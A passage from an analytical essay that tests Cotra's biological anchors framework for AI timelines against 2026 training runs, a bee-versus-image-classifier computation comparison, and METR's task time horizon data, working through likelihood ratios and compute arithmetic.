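The short horizon anchor concerns a brain-sized model trained on short data points, and nobody has built one. By the calculation on Greenblatt's post, a run of 1e27 FLOP suits a model that uses about 1.2 trillion parameters for each token. Such a model would use roughly 1e13 FLOP per subjective second, a hundredth of Cotra's figure for the brain and a thousandth of her figure for a transformative model. Astral Codex Ten nevertheless considers the anchor ruled out already, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and are still not AGI.

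Current models are a good test of one version of the lifetime anchor because they are small. Cotra thought the anchor was most likely to hold if a model running on 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second could be transformative after training on data points of one to ten seconds. Models have now passed that size without becoming transformative. Her other version requires a brain-sized model that learns from far less data than the trends imply, and today's runs provide little evidence about that version.

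How much this result supports Cotra's forecast also depends on the forecast it is compared with. Someone who expected TAI as soon as computers could match a brain might have put 90% on thresholds below 7e29 FLOP, and so only 10% on a run of that size failing to produce TAI. Cotra's weights imply about a 96% chance of failure. The likelihood ratio is 9.6 in her favour, which moves a reader from even odds between the two forecasts to 91% on hers. Against a sceptic who was sure that every run would fail, the ratio is 0.96, so the odds barely change.

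### When a run fails for some other reason

A run above the threshold can fail, although the examples so far assume that it always succeeds. A developer with unsuitable data or a poor method can use ten times the computation that TAI would have needed and still not produce it.

Let w be the weight on thresholds below the size of the run, and let q be the chance that the run falls short even though the threshold is that low. After a failure, the weight becomes

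w × q / (1 − w × (1 − q))

If q is zero, the weight falls to zero. If w is 5% and q is one half, the weight falls only to 2.6%, and the other weights grow by less than 3%. Cotra's 2020 rule uses the same formula, with q rising from zero at 1e23 FLOP to one at 1e27 FLOP.

Grok 4 shows why q may be high. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had. If they are right, multiplying Grok 4's computation by an average rate of algorithmic progress would count improvements that xAI did not use.

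A shortage of data can also be the problem. The 2028 run in the table would have 15 times the computation of the 2026 run, and a more efficient network design might double the gain to 30 times. But *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that the developer will have less than a quarter of the text it needs, which might reduce the gain to about 20 times.

A smaller training run could be a stronger test of the forecast than a larger one if it uses a better training method. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI probably used more computation in total to develop GPT-5, once experiments are included, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Cotra's thresholds count only a single run, so experiments that lead to a better method count as algorithmic progress, not as computation toward the threshold.

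Repeated failures would normally make this excuse less plausible. If four developers each had an independent 50% chance of wasting a sufficiently large run, the chance that all four did so would be about 6%. However, the leading companies use similar data and methods, so they could easily all make the same mistake. Four failed runs are therefore better evidence than one, but weaker evidence than four independent failures would be.

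### Byrnes's objection about brain-like algorithms

Steven Byrnes, who researches how brain-like AI might work, thinks deep learning runs may be testing the wrong thing. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021), he supposes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from a deep neural network, one that people could understand but have not yet worked out. He doesn't fully believe this, and he grants that Cotra more or less explicitly rejected it. But if it is true, his answer to the AlphaStar argument is that people "can't use an algorithm that doesn't yet exist."

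On this view, the data requirements of GPT-3 and AlphaStar are not evidence of how much experience a brain-like algorithm would need. Byrnes also thinks Cotra's comparison with manufactured goods counts the inefficiency of human technology twice. At 5e9 FLOP per joule, a computer performing 1e15 FLOP per second would draw 200 kilowatts, while a brain draws 20 watts. Expressing the brain's work in FLOP therefore already includes a 10,000-fold loss of efficiency, and multiplying by another thousand would imply a 200-megawatt machine.

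Byrnes expects the true adjustment to go the other way, toward less computation. For example, a simple circuit that produces a steady rhythm in the nervous system might need 30 neurons. A programmer who understood the circuit could replace it with one line of code for a sine wave, which takes far less computation than simulating the neurons. Byrnes thinks it plausible, meaning a probability above about 25%, that once someone understands the brain's algorithm, a full training run would cost less than $10 million. Turning the discovery into an industrial system might then take less than ten years.

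If Byrnes is right, no number of failed deep learning runs can rule out a threshold near 1e24. Those runs still count against the anchor in Cotra's calculation, because her thresholds are for the methods of 2020 and whatever researchers could design within a few years of them. An algorithm that nobody has discovered by 2026 is outside that definition. In her framework it would be a sudden jump in algorithmic progress, which her smooth trend does not include. A reader can accept that 2026 runs have passed most of the lifetime anchor's range and still give some probability to an early date for Byrnes's reason. But evidence for or against his scenario would have to come from neuroscience, or from someone building such an algorithm.

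### Whether the 2026 models have fallen short

The update also requires agreement that a training run has failed to produce transformative AI. By Cotra's 2020 definition, it plainly has, since nothing like 30% annual economic growth is in sight. Her 2022 revision requires only that AI automate most AI research, and the 2026 models are much closer to meeting that standard.

It is hard to say how close current models are to transformative AI. METR (2026) collected the available estimates in July. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gives a self-reported productivity gain of around 4 times, and a separate METR study found around 2 times, but both recommend treating these figures with great caution. Anthropic also said its staff were merging 8 times as many lines of code, which is difficult to translate into research progress. Of 18 people who answered a survey, 4 thought Mythos Preview could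 replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

METR later found that AI had roughly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress. This is better evidence, but a doubling is well short of the tenfold speed-up Cotra used as an illustration in 2022. So the 2026 models have probably failed the lower test too, though nobody can measure the margin well.

Whether a training run counts for or against the low-compute anchors can depend on the definition of transformative AI. Suppose the next generation of models automated AI research with between 1e30 and 1e31 FLOP in 2020 terms. If that counts as transformative, the threshold would lie between the medians of the lifetime and short horizon anchors, in the lowest part of Cotra's distribution, and the run would favour those anchors. If transformative AI requires the economy to grow ten times faster, and it has not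 yet done so, the same run would count against them. Anyone applying the rule therefore has to choose a definition before the run and keep to it afterwards.

### Kokotajlo's lower thresholds

Kokotajlo is more exposed to this test than Cotra. In his review beneath *Draft report on AI timelines* he wrote that the threshold distribution should be "substantially to the left" of hers, and worried that it might move left faster than she projected. He didn't give numbers there, but his later remark that changing only this distribution would produce a median of about 2030 makes it possible to work one out. On Cotra's trends, the largest run of 2030 costs about $5.7 billion, a dollar buys 1.6e18 FLOP, and algorithms are 16 times better than in 2020:

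5.7e9 dollars × 1.6e18 FLOP per dollar × 16 ≈ 1.5e29 FLOP

So his median threshold was about 1.5e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, roughly 200,000 times lower than Cotra's median for medium horizons.

If algorithms have improved threefold a year, the 2026 run has already passed Kokotajlo's median threshold by a factor of nearly five. The probability that a run of that size fails to produce transformative AI is at most one half on Kokotajlo's thresholds and about 96% on Cotra's, so a failure favours hers by a ratio of about 2. If algorithms have improved only at Cotra's rate, the run is still almost 30 times too small to reach his median, and its failure is very weak evidence against his thresholds.

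Kokotajlo's low thresholds are also hard to reconcile with fast algorithmic progress. Cotra's model gives a median date of 2025 if it uses both and keeps her forecasts for spending and prices. Anyone who accepts the threefold rate and still expects TAI around 2030 needs either a higher threshold than his remark implies or a reason to think that progress on language models overstates progress towards TAI.

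The expected 2028 run would be a clearer test because it passes 1.5e29 at either rate of progress. Suppose algorithms keep improving threefold a year, making the run equivalent to about 1e32, and that Kokotajlo's distribution puts 80% of its probability below that level while Cotra's puts 25%. Failure to produce transformative AI would then have a probability of 20% on his view and 75% on hers, a likelihood ratio of nearly 4 in her favour. Success would give a ratio of 3.2 in his favour.

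His one possible defence is that he wanted to use the framework to forecast the "point of no return" instead of TAI. After that point, people can no longer do much to reduce the risks from AI. It could come years before AI has any effect on economic growth, and people might not recognise it when it comes. A run that produced no TAI would not show that the point of no return was still ahead, so the test can check his thresholds only if they are thresholds for TAI.

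## Comparing bees with image classifiers of similar computing power

The neural network anchors assume that a transformative model would do about ten times as much computation per second as a human brain. Nobody can check that ratio on humans before TAI exists, but researchers can check it sooner on small animals, because some existing models already do as much computation as an insect brain. If brains are a good guide to how much computation models need, a model with one to ten times the computing power of a bee's brain should be able to do what a bee does.

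Cotra used this inference in 2020. She likened DeepMind's StarCraft program to a honeybee, and judged that vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using similar amounts of computation. She also thought it reasonable to call GPT-3, which uses somewhat more computation, more sophisticated than a bee. These were impressions, because she had no test that both a bee and a program could take. Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, looked for such a test and published the results in 2021.

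Shor compared bees and models on few-shot image classification, which means sorting new pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. Performance on this task gives some indication of meta-learning. Shor admitted that the theoretical case for it was not very strong and that its main attraction was practical, since people had already tested both bees and models on it. Arithmetic would have been uninformative, because a brain uses quadrillions of FLOP to add two numbers that a computer can add with one, and nobody concludes from this that TAI is easy. A task that evolution has prepared the animal for would also be unsuitable, because the animal would start with knowledge that the model lacks.

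### The bees and the classifier

The bees' score comes from an experiment that Zhang, Srinivasan and colleagues published in 2004. A honeybee flew into a maze with three chambers and saw a sample picture on the first wall. It passed through a hole in that wall and faced four pictures, each with a tube. Only the tube at the matching picture led to sugar water. The pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a circular flower, a plant stem and a landscape. During training, each bee made about 80 rewarded visits over three days and only had to find an exact copy of the sample. The experimenters kept moving the correct picture so that bees could not memorise its position, and a control test ruled out the possibility that they were using smell.

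They then replaced the four pictures with new ones, and the correct choice was a different picture from the same category as the sample. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The bees had done no better at finding exact copies, which suggests that something other than the categories was limiting their accuracy. Shor attributed the limit to their eyesight. Each picture would have looked about as sharp as a 20-by-20-pixel image from where the bees seem to have made their choice.

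For the model, Shor used CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Published models scored between about 70% and 90% at choosing among five categories after one example of each. Shor took the lowest scorer because its score was closest to the bees'. Lee, Maji and colleagues presented this model in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (2019). A neural network turns each picture into a list of features, and a simple linear classifier uses the labelled examples to draw boundaries between the categories. They trained the network on 60,000 small practice tasks.

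The model scored 72.8%. The bees had only four options, so Shor estimated that they would have scored about 55% with five. The model was somewhat more accurate, but its pictures may have been easier, since the two kinds of flower in the maze look very similar.

### What each one spends on a picture

Shor assumed that bee neurons work like human ones and estimated the bee's computation with the method Carlsmith used for the human brain. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses.

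- passing signals: 1e9 synapses × 0.3 firings per second × 10 FLOP = 3e9 FLOP per second
- deciding when to fire: 1e6 neurons × 1e4 FLOP per second = 1e10 FLOP per second
- whole brain: about 1.3e10 FLOP per second
- the third of the brain that handles learning and much of vision: about 4e9 FLOP per second
- one choice lasting five seconds: 2e10 FLOP

The five-second figure is a guess. The experimenters reported that ten minutes of testing involved about two visits per bee. With about ten bees, that allows 30 seconds per visit, and Shor assumed that the choice itself took much less time.

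Shor estimated the model's compute by starting from ResNet-18, a network that needs about 5e8 FLOP to process a 112 by 112 pixel picture, and scaling down for the model's fewer layers and smaller pictures. This gave 2e7 FLOP, a thousandth of the figure for the bee. Shor said a direct count from the published design would probably be more accurate, but did not know how to make one.

Counting the operations directly gives a very different answer. Lee and colleagues list four blocks of three layers, with 64, 160, 320 and 640 filters. Each filter covers a patch of three by three positions, and the picture shrinks by half in each direction after every block. The number of multiplications in a layer is the number of positions, times nine, times the number of filters feeding into it, times its own number of filters. The second layer of the second block, for example, takes 256 × 9 × 160 × 160, or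 about 59 million multiplications. The four blocks take about 77, 142, 147 and 147 million, or 5.1e8 in total. Each multiplication is followed by an addition, which brings the count to about 1e9 FLOP.

This is 50 times Shor's estimate, and it reduces the gap between bee and model from 1,000 to about 20. The scaling went wrong because ResNet-18 shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width before most of its layers process it, while the smaller network processes its picture at full size in the first block and has wider later layers.

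Other choices could move the gap in either direction. On each visit a bee may look at the sample and all four candidates, while the model's figure covers a single picture. Counting five pictures would reduce the gap to about fourfold. The gap would widen if the model needed less computation, and a commenter on Shor's study said that engineers can cut the computation of such networks at least tenfold with little loss of accuracy, by storing numbers less precisely or deleting connections that hardly matter. *Meta-Learning with Network Pruning* (2020) removed connections from the same type of network during training and scored 0.2% higher than an unpruned baseline on a similar benchmark. But the method retrains the network after pruning, and some versions restore the deleted connections, so the result doesn't show that the finished network needed less computation.

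### What the gap does to the forecast

Shor reasoned that if bees use a thousand times more computation than a model of similar ability, a transformative model might need a thousand times less than a human brain. Carlsmith's range for the brain is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second, so the model would need 1e10 to 1e14. Cotra's central estimate is 1e16. This change alone moves the median in Cotra's model from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor called the calculation very naive and advised moving only to 2045.

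A rough check gives nearly the same date. In Cotra's formula, a model one-tenth the size needs 1/63 as much computation to train. Going from 1e16 to 1e12 FLOP per second takes four such steps, which reduces training computation by a factor of about 16 million. Under her trends, affordable computation grows tenfold every two and a half years, so the median moves about 18 years earlier, to 2034.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, liked the study but thought the comparison favoured the model. Lee's network only classifies images, while a bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge depth. Shah also expected bees to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as stylised drawings. Motivation further complicates the comparison, since a bee might recognise the right picture 90% of the time but fly to it only 60% of the time because it sometimes wants to do something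 else.

A participant in the discussion doubted the point about unfamiliar pictures, recalling that bees were surprisingly narrow and bad at abstract shapes. The literature Shor reviewed supports Shah's point. In one experiment, bees sorted abstract figures by whether they were symmetrical, with about 85% accuracy. In others, they told human faces apart and learned to distinguish Monet's paintings from Picasso's.

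Shah accepted that a transformative model might also be more specialised than a person, but he expected the difference to be much smaller than the one between a bee and an image classifier. He guessed that the comparison was off by a factor of about 50. A transformative model would then need one-twentieth as much computation as a human brain, and the median forecast for its arrival would be about 2045.

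His correction and the direct count fix separate faults, so a reader who accepts both should apply both. The gap of 20 then shrinks and reverses, so the model needs about two and a half times as much computation as the bee. The dates in this table come from the rough method above. The last column compares Cotra's assumption with a rival view described below.

| Comparison | Implied size of a transformative model, FLOP per second | Median date | Likelihood ratio |
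|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's estimate: bee uses 1,000 times more | 1e12 | 2034 | 0.3 |
| Direct count, or Shor's estimate with Shah's correction: bee uses 20 times more | 5e13 | 2042 | 1.2 |
| Direct count with Shah's correction: model uses 2.5 times more | 2.5e15 | 2049 | 2.3 |

The models of 2026 are further evidence against the first row. If a transformative model needed only 1e12 FLOP per second, the median threshold for medium horizons would fall from 3e34 FLOP to about 2e27. Even if the computation required halves only every three years, the slow end of Cotra's range, a run of 1e27 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 4e27 with 2020 algorithms, which is above that threshold. A run of that size is also suitable for training a model that uses about 1e13 FLOP per subjective second, ten times what the first row requires. Yet no model of 2026 has been transformative by Cotra's 2020 definition.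 Anyone who still believes in a thousandfold gap has to suppose that the horizon is long or that developers are training their models badly.

### Whether the comparison could have failed

The result surprised Shor, who had expected bees to use less computation than models. Shor still concluded that it gave the biological approach some support, because a factor of 1,000 is not much larger than the uncertainty in estimates of brain computation, which Shor put at a factor of 100. A much larger discrepancy would have made the approach suspect, but Shor did not say how large.

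Cotra's own uncertainty suggests how far off a result must be to count against her assumption. When she moved from brains to models, she raised the median tenfold and added about two powers of ten to the standard deviation. Suppose that her assumption, applied to bees, is centred on a model with ten times a bee's computing power and has a standard deviation of two powers of ten. About 95% of the probability then lies between a thousandth of a bee's computing power and 100,000 times a bee's. Only a result outside that range would be a clear failure, and Shor's estimate is at its lower edge.

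Someone who thinks that brains are no guide to models might assign equal probability to each of the 12 powers of ten between a millionth of a bee's computation and a million bees' worth. The likelihood ratios in the table compare Cotra's assumption with this view. Shor's original estimate counts against her assumption by about three to one, although Shor took it as mild support. With the direct count and Shah's correction, the result favours her assumption by 2.3 to 1, which would raise a reader's probability for it from 50% to 70%. Her assumption is so broad that even the best possible result, a model that needed exactly ten bees' worth of computation, would have favoured it by only 2.4 to 1.

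Shor's conclusion also shows how a framework can accommodate a result, because it uses the factor of 1,000 both to support the method and to justify estimating a smaller transformative model. Both uses can be reasonable, but if the gap had been just as large in the other direction, a forecaster could have kept the method in the same way and moved the date later.

Uncertainty about how much computation brains do also matters less than it seems, because Shor treated bee and human neurons alike. Alexander observes in *Biological Anchors* that some computation may happen inside dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, but he thinks Carlsmith's range is wide enough unless all the unknowns push the estimate in the same direction. If they did, and every neuron did 100 times more computation than the central estimate, the figures for both brains would rise a hundredfold. The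 gap between bee and classifier would grow by the same factor, and since Shor divides the human figure by that gap, the size of the transformative model would not change. It remains uncertain how much of its brain a bee uses for the task, how long it takes and whether the classifier is really its equal.

### How much of the brain the task needs

Shor assumed that a third of the bee's brain was working on the pictures. In a similar comparison for people, Carlsmith guessed that image classification takes between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex. If those shares hold for the third of the bee's brain that Shor counted, the bee uses between 6e7 and 2e9 FLOP per choice. By the direct count, the classifier then uses between half and about 17 times as much computation as the bee. Cotra's assumed factor of ten is within that range.

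Recent work on bees points towards the small shares. In 2025 researchers built a digital model of a bee's brain to study how bees learn patterns by moving past them. According to the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*, the model could recognise human faces with only a small network of artificial neurons. It was much better at telling a plus sign from a multiplication sign when it scanned only the lower half of each pattern, as real bees do. *Honeybee visual cognition*, a thesis from Queen Mary University of London, had already argued that bees can recognise and classify complex images without storing pictures of them or doing advanced computations.

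These findings lower the estimate of how much computation the bee uses, but they also lower the estimate of how much a machine needs, because the Sheffield model is a small program that does some of what bees do. Lee's network was only one way to classify pictures, and nobody designed it to minimize computation. On a task this narrow, neither the bee's brain nor the network shows how much computation the task requires.

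The same problem affects comparisons with people. *estimating brain equivalent compute from image recognition* compares an image model with the first region of the human visual cortex and scales the result up to the whole brain. The resulting estimate is low compared with Cotra's, but the author realised after collecting most of the data that the visual cortex does much more than recognise still pictures.

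Language models avoid the problem of narrowness, though no animal does the same tasks. *gpt 175bee* compares a model's parameters with a bee's billion synapses, which makes GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the size of 175 bees. The human neocortex, the brain's outer layer, equals about 140,000 bees. A commenter on *gpt 175bee* thought that current models get ten to a hundred times more out of each parameter than a brain does out of each synapse, at least when developers train them for a very long time. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would have nearly as many parameters as the brain has synapses, so the commenter's impression, like Shor's estimate, suggests that the model could be smaller.

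### Training a bee

All these comparisons concern the compute needed to run a model, and a commenter on Shor's study objected that most of the resources go into training. Cotra's formula gives an estimate of the compute needed to train a model comparable to a bee. Ten times the bee's 1.3e10 FLOP per second is 1.3e11, which implies about 4 billion parameters and, with the constant used earlier, 8e10 data points. Training would take about 1e22 FLOP with a horizon of one second and 3e26 FLOP with a horizon of 30,000 seconds.

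Training Lee's network took about 2e16 FLOP, half a million times less than the lower figure, if each practice task involved about 100 pictures and learning from a picture takes three times as much computation as classifying it. Shah's objection applies even more strongly here, because the formula is for a model that does everything a bee does.

This calculation gives a date for a weaker system, which critics found missing from the framework. In an online discussion of the forecast, one participant restated a critic's argument that AI already seemed about as impressive as a bee or a raven, while the framework would not predict this until about 2030. The participant wanted to see the arithmetic. Under Cotra's 2020 trends, the training run for a bee with a horizon of 30,000 seconds becomes affordable by about 2024, or earlier with a shorter horizon.

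But the participant also doubted that AI had matched these animals, except perhaps in vision, and there is no agreed way to settle the question. In a similar dispute over cats, one person argued that a patient trainer can teach some cats to recognise commands and perform tricks, which VPT, a program that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft, cannot learn to do. The same person was not sure what it would mean for VPT to do so, since it does not interact with the world in that way. A commenter on Shor's study suggested a broader test: combine existing algorithms in a drone and see how much of a bee's behaviour it could reproduce. This would answer most of Shah's objection about narrowness, and the result could be used to check the formula's date for a bee.

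## Whether longer tasks cost proportionally more computation to learn

The bee comparison concerns the size of the model. Cotra was less sure about the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change improved the model. Her formula makes training computation proportional to the horizon, so training a model on data points of 17 minutes would take about a thousand times as much computation as training one of the same size on data points of one second. Data points of 12 days would take about a million times as much.

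Years should pass between these steps. Under Cotra's 2020 trends, affordable computation takes about seven and a half years to grow a thousandfold. In practice, effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes about three years. AI should therefore master work with quick feedback well before work with slow feedback, and the gap should be roughly predictable.

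Proportionality is partly true by definition, however. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) point out in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* that Cotra defined effective horizon length to rise in proportion to the data required, and that it covers rare and noisy rewards as well as delayed ones. If a task turns out to need ten times as much data, its effective horizon is ten times longer. The claim can only be tested if something observable in advance, such as the delay before feedback, predicts how much computation a task will need.

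### An experiment with handwritten digits

Hilton and colleagues tested the effect of delay directly. Their model classified handwritten digits one at a time and immediately got a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if wrong. The digits came in random order, so its answers didn't affect which digit came next.

In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm assigns credit for a reward to past actions. In this task, only the latest answer affects the reward, but the researchers made the algorithm spread the credit over a window of roughly h answers, fading with distance. They varied h from 1 to 256. At 256, nearly all the credit goes to answers that had no effect on the reward, so the learning signal is much noisier even though the task is no harder. They repeated this with models spanning a 512-fold range of parameter counts, and counted how many digits it took to train each model to 99%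 accuracy.

They expected the following relation:

Digits needed ≈ a + b × h

The term a comes from noise in the task itself, and b × h comes from giving credit to the wrong answers. Averaging over twice as many examples halves the noise, so the number of examples needed rises in proportion to the total noise. The results followed this line closely, though less well for large models and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the number of digits needed fell as h rose, which the researchers suspected was due to a problem with their settings.

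The relation is a straight line that doesn't pass through zero, so the data needed is roughly proportional to the horizon only once b × h is much larger than a. Suppose a is 100 times b. Raising the horizon from 1 to 1,000 then multiplies the data needed by about 11, while raising it from 1,000 to a million multiplies it by about 900. A forecaster who measured the data needed at a horizon of 1 and multiplied by a million would overestimate it a hundredfold, which corresponds to five years under Cotra's trends. Hilton and colleagues do not know whether a is negligible for any realistic set of tasks.

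The experiment also leaves out a difficulty that could make long tasks take more computation to learn than the line implies. A model that guesses digits at random is right a tenth of the time, so it always has some successes to learn from. But random actions on a week-long programming project will practically never succeed, and without successes the model gets no useful signal.

The researchers also found that using computation efficiently means training a model of a given size about 2,000 times longer on a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 than on the digits with a horizon of 1. A longer horizon is a plausible reason for the difference, but the researchers had no independent measurement of Dota's horizon to check this.

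### Developers can shorten the horizon

The experiment held the training method fixed, but developers can choose theirs. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a summary of work at Epoch AI, compares balancing a pole on one's hand, where feedback takes less than a second, with running a company, where it can take years, so the horizons could differ by a factor of 100 million. But a model can learn most of what it needs to run a company from tasks with quick feedback and then practise on progressively harder ones.

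For example, suppose a developer trains a model on data points of which 99.9% have a horizon of one second and 0.1% have a horizon of 30,000 seconds. The average horizon is about 31 seconds, so training takes about a thousandth of the computation it would take if every data point had the longer horizon. The formula could therefore be correct for each phase of training, but someone who applied it using only the final task's 30,000-second horizon would overestimate the total computation by a factor of about a thousand.

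The author tentatively concludes that the horizon can't be used in practice to estimate the computation needed to train TAI, and suggests leaning towards shorter horizons because developers have so far been good at turning long problems into short ones. Recent work on AI agents also treats the horizon as something developers can adjust. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) deals with agents that take a series of actions and get a single reward at the end, and cites Hilton and colleagues' result to support adjusting the number of steps to the agent's competence.

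### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's task time horizon looks like the measurement that Cotra's formula needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and it is now one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025.

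The latest figures are METR's results on a new set of tasks, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

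Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed for one learning signal, while METR's is the time a person needs to do the task. These can be very different for the same piece of work. A program that took someone a week to write contains thousands of words and symbols, and a language model learning to predict them gets feedback on each one. An investor may spend a minute choosing a share and then wait a year to learn whether the choice was good.

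METR's figure also differs from the time an agent spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A task that takes a person 40 hours may therefore take a model far fewer than 40 subjective hours.

Human time is also an uneven guide to how hard a task is for AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.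 If human time were a good stand-in for effective horizon, each of these tenfold increases should have required about ten times as much computation.

### Comparing the growth rates

With those warnings, we can compare the growth of task length with the growth of effective compute. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At a middle value of 170 days, the horizon doubles 2.15 times a year, so it grows about 4.4-fold, while effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year.

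If models stayed the same size and all the extra computation went into longer horizons, proportionality would imply a tenfold increase in task length as well. But developers also build bigger models, which can easily explain the missing factor of 2.3. In Cotra's formula, a model with 1.6 times the parameters takes 2.3 times as much computation to train.

The last column of the table shows how much effective compute grew during each tenfold increase in task length, assuming effective compute grew tenfold a year throughout.

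| Doubling time | Growth in task length per year | Effective compute for tasks ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days (historical) | 3.3-fold | 80-fold |
| 185 days (2024) | 3.9-fold | 48-fold |
| 170 days (middle value) | 4.4-fold | 35-fold |
| 135 days (2025) | 6.5-fold | 17-fold |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 10-fold | 10-fold |

Strict proportionality at a fixed model size would give a figure of 10. A figure well below 10 would count against the framework, because long tasks would then take less computation to learn than the formula implies. None of the figures is below 10, and the latest is almost exactly 10.

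The match is probably a coincidence. It depends on assuming that effective compute was still growing tenfold a year in late 2026, but METR found that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed. If that means effective compute grows by twice as many powers of ten each year, and other companies have sped up as much, it is growing a hundredfold a year and the last figure in the table becomes 100.

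The doubling times are fairly certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons are much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

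So the comparison tests the framework only if three conditions hold. Effective horizon must rise in proportion to human working time, and Fithian's result is evidence against this. We must know how model size has changed, but companies rarely publish the sizes of their models. Finally, the computation used to learn long tasks must have grown at the same rate as effective compute. This was almost certainly false after 2024, when developers began to expand reinforcement learning much faster than the rest of training.

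### Checking the amount of computation

The formula can also be used to estimate how much computation a given task length should take. Suppose OpenAI trained Astra with about 1e27 FLOP, and that it has the size which suits such a run: 1.2 trillion parameters and 1e13 FLOP per subjective second. With the constant used earlier, a model of that size needs about 8e12 data points. If each data point is a working week of 40 hours, or 144,000 seconds, then:

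1e13 × 144,000 × 8e12 ≈ 1e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms

Six years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year make a training run of 1e27 FLOP equivalent to one of about 7e29 FLOP, so Astra would have learned week-long tasks with roughly a fifteenth of the computation that the formula requires. At Cotra's slower rate of algorithmic progress, it would have used less than 1/2,000 of the required computation.

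A fifteenfold gap is small in this framework, and it could disappear if Astra needs a fifteenth as much experience as a person to do the same job. The gap also depends on which tasks count. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the task horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. For 16-minute data points, the formula gives about 8e28 FLOP, a ninth of what the run is worth. Whether the formula's requirement is too high or well below what the run is worth therefore depends on the measure of task length.

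### Other reasons for task length to grow

AI may become able to complete longer tasks just by making fewer mistakes. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of a task will finish a 69-minute task half the time. If the chance falls to 0.5%, it will finish a 138-minute task half the time, without any training on longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes much of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete to better reliability and to agents adapting to their mistakes. If that is right, AI would master short tasks first even if a learning signal took no more computation to get from long tasks than from short ones.

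Reinforcement learning is the other obvious candidate. After 2024, developers used it to train models to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. This training had used little computation before, so developers could expand it much faster than their total computation. *METR Time Horizons* calculated that task length had been growing about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold. It expected this growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computation and could no longer grow faster than the total. Faisal's figure for November 2026 is still about tenfold a year, so growth had not yet slowed.

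That prediction is close to the framework's logic, since it assumes that long tasks require additional training. But more reinforcement learning did not always help as much as people expected. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments for a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours.

A third possibility is that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer, as Cotra argued on Planned Obsolescence in March 2026. This would change what a long horizon means. Several people can't usefully split the job of fixing one failing test, because each step depends on the last. They can split a day-long project, such as a simple browser game, but the parts keep affecting each other. A month-long project usually benefits from being split, and almost any project that takes years is already a collection of smaller ones. Cotra could think of few exceptions,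 perhaps a mathematician who works on one hard conjecture for a year.

If this is right, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the individual tasks. Cotra doubts that this division of labor will work completely. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might be a two-month task. But agents are cheap and patient, and can keep far more thorough records than a human team would.

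METR already counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task. A large software project is harder to classify. Cotra reports a colleague's suggestion that the time a large team would take might be a better measure of difficulty than the time one person would take. The two are about the same for tasks of up to 20 hours or so, and could then diverge quickly. METR's horizon might therefore rise quickly from weeks to years while the longest indivisible piece of work an agent has to do hardly changes. That rise would be almost no evidence of how much computation it takes to learn an indivisible task, even though proportionality would appear to fail because task length would be growing much faster than computation.

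### Which of Cotra's horizons remain plausible

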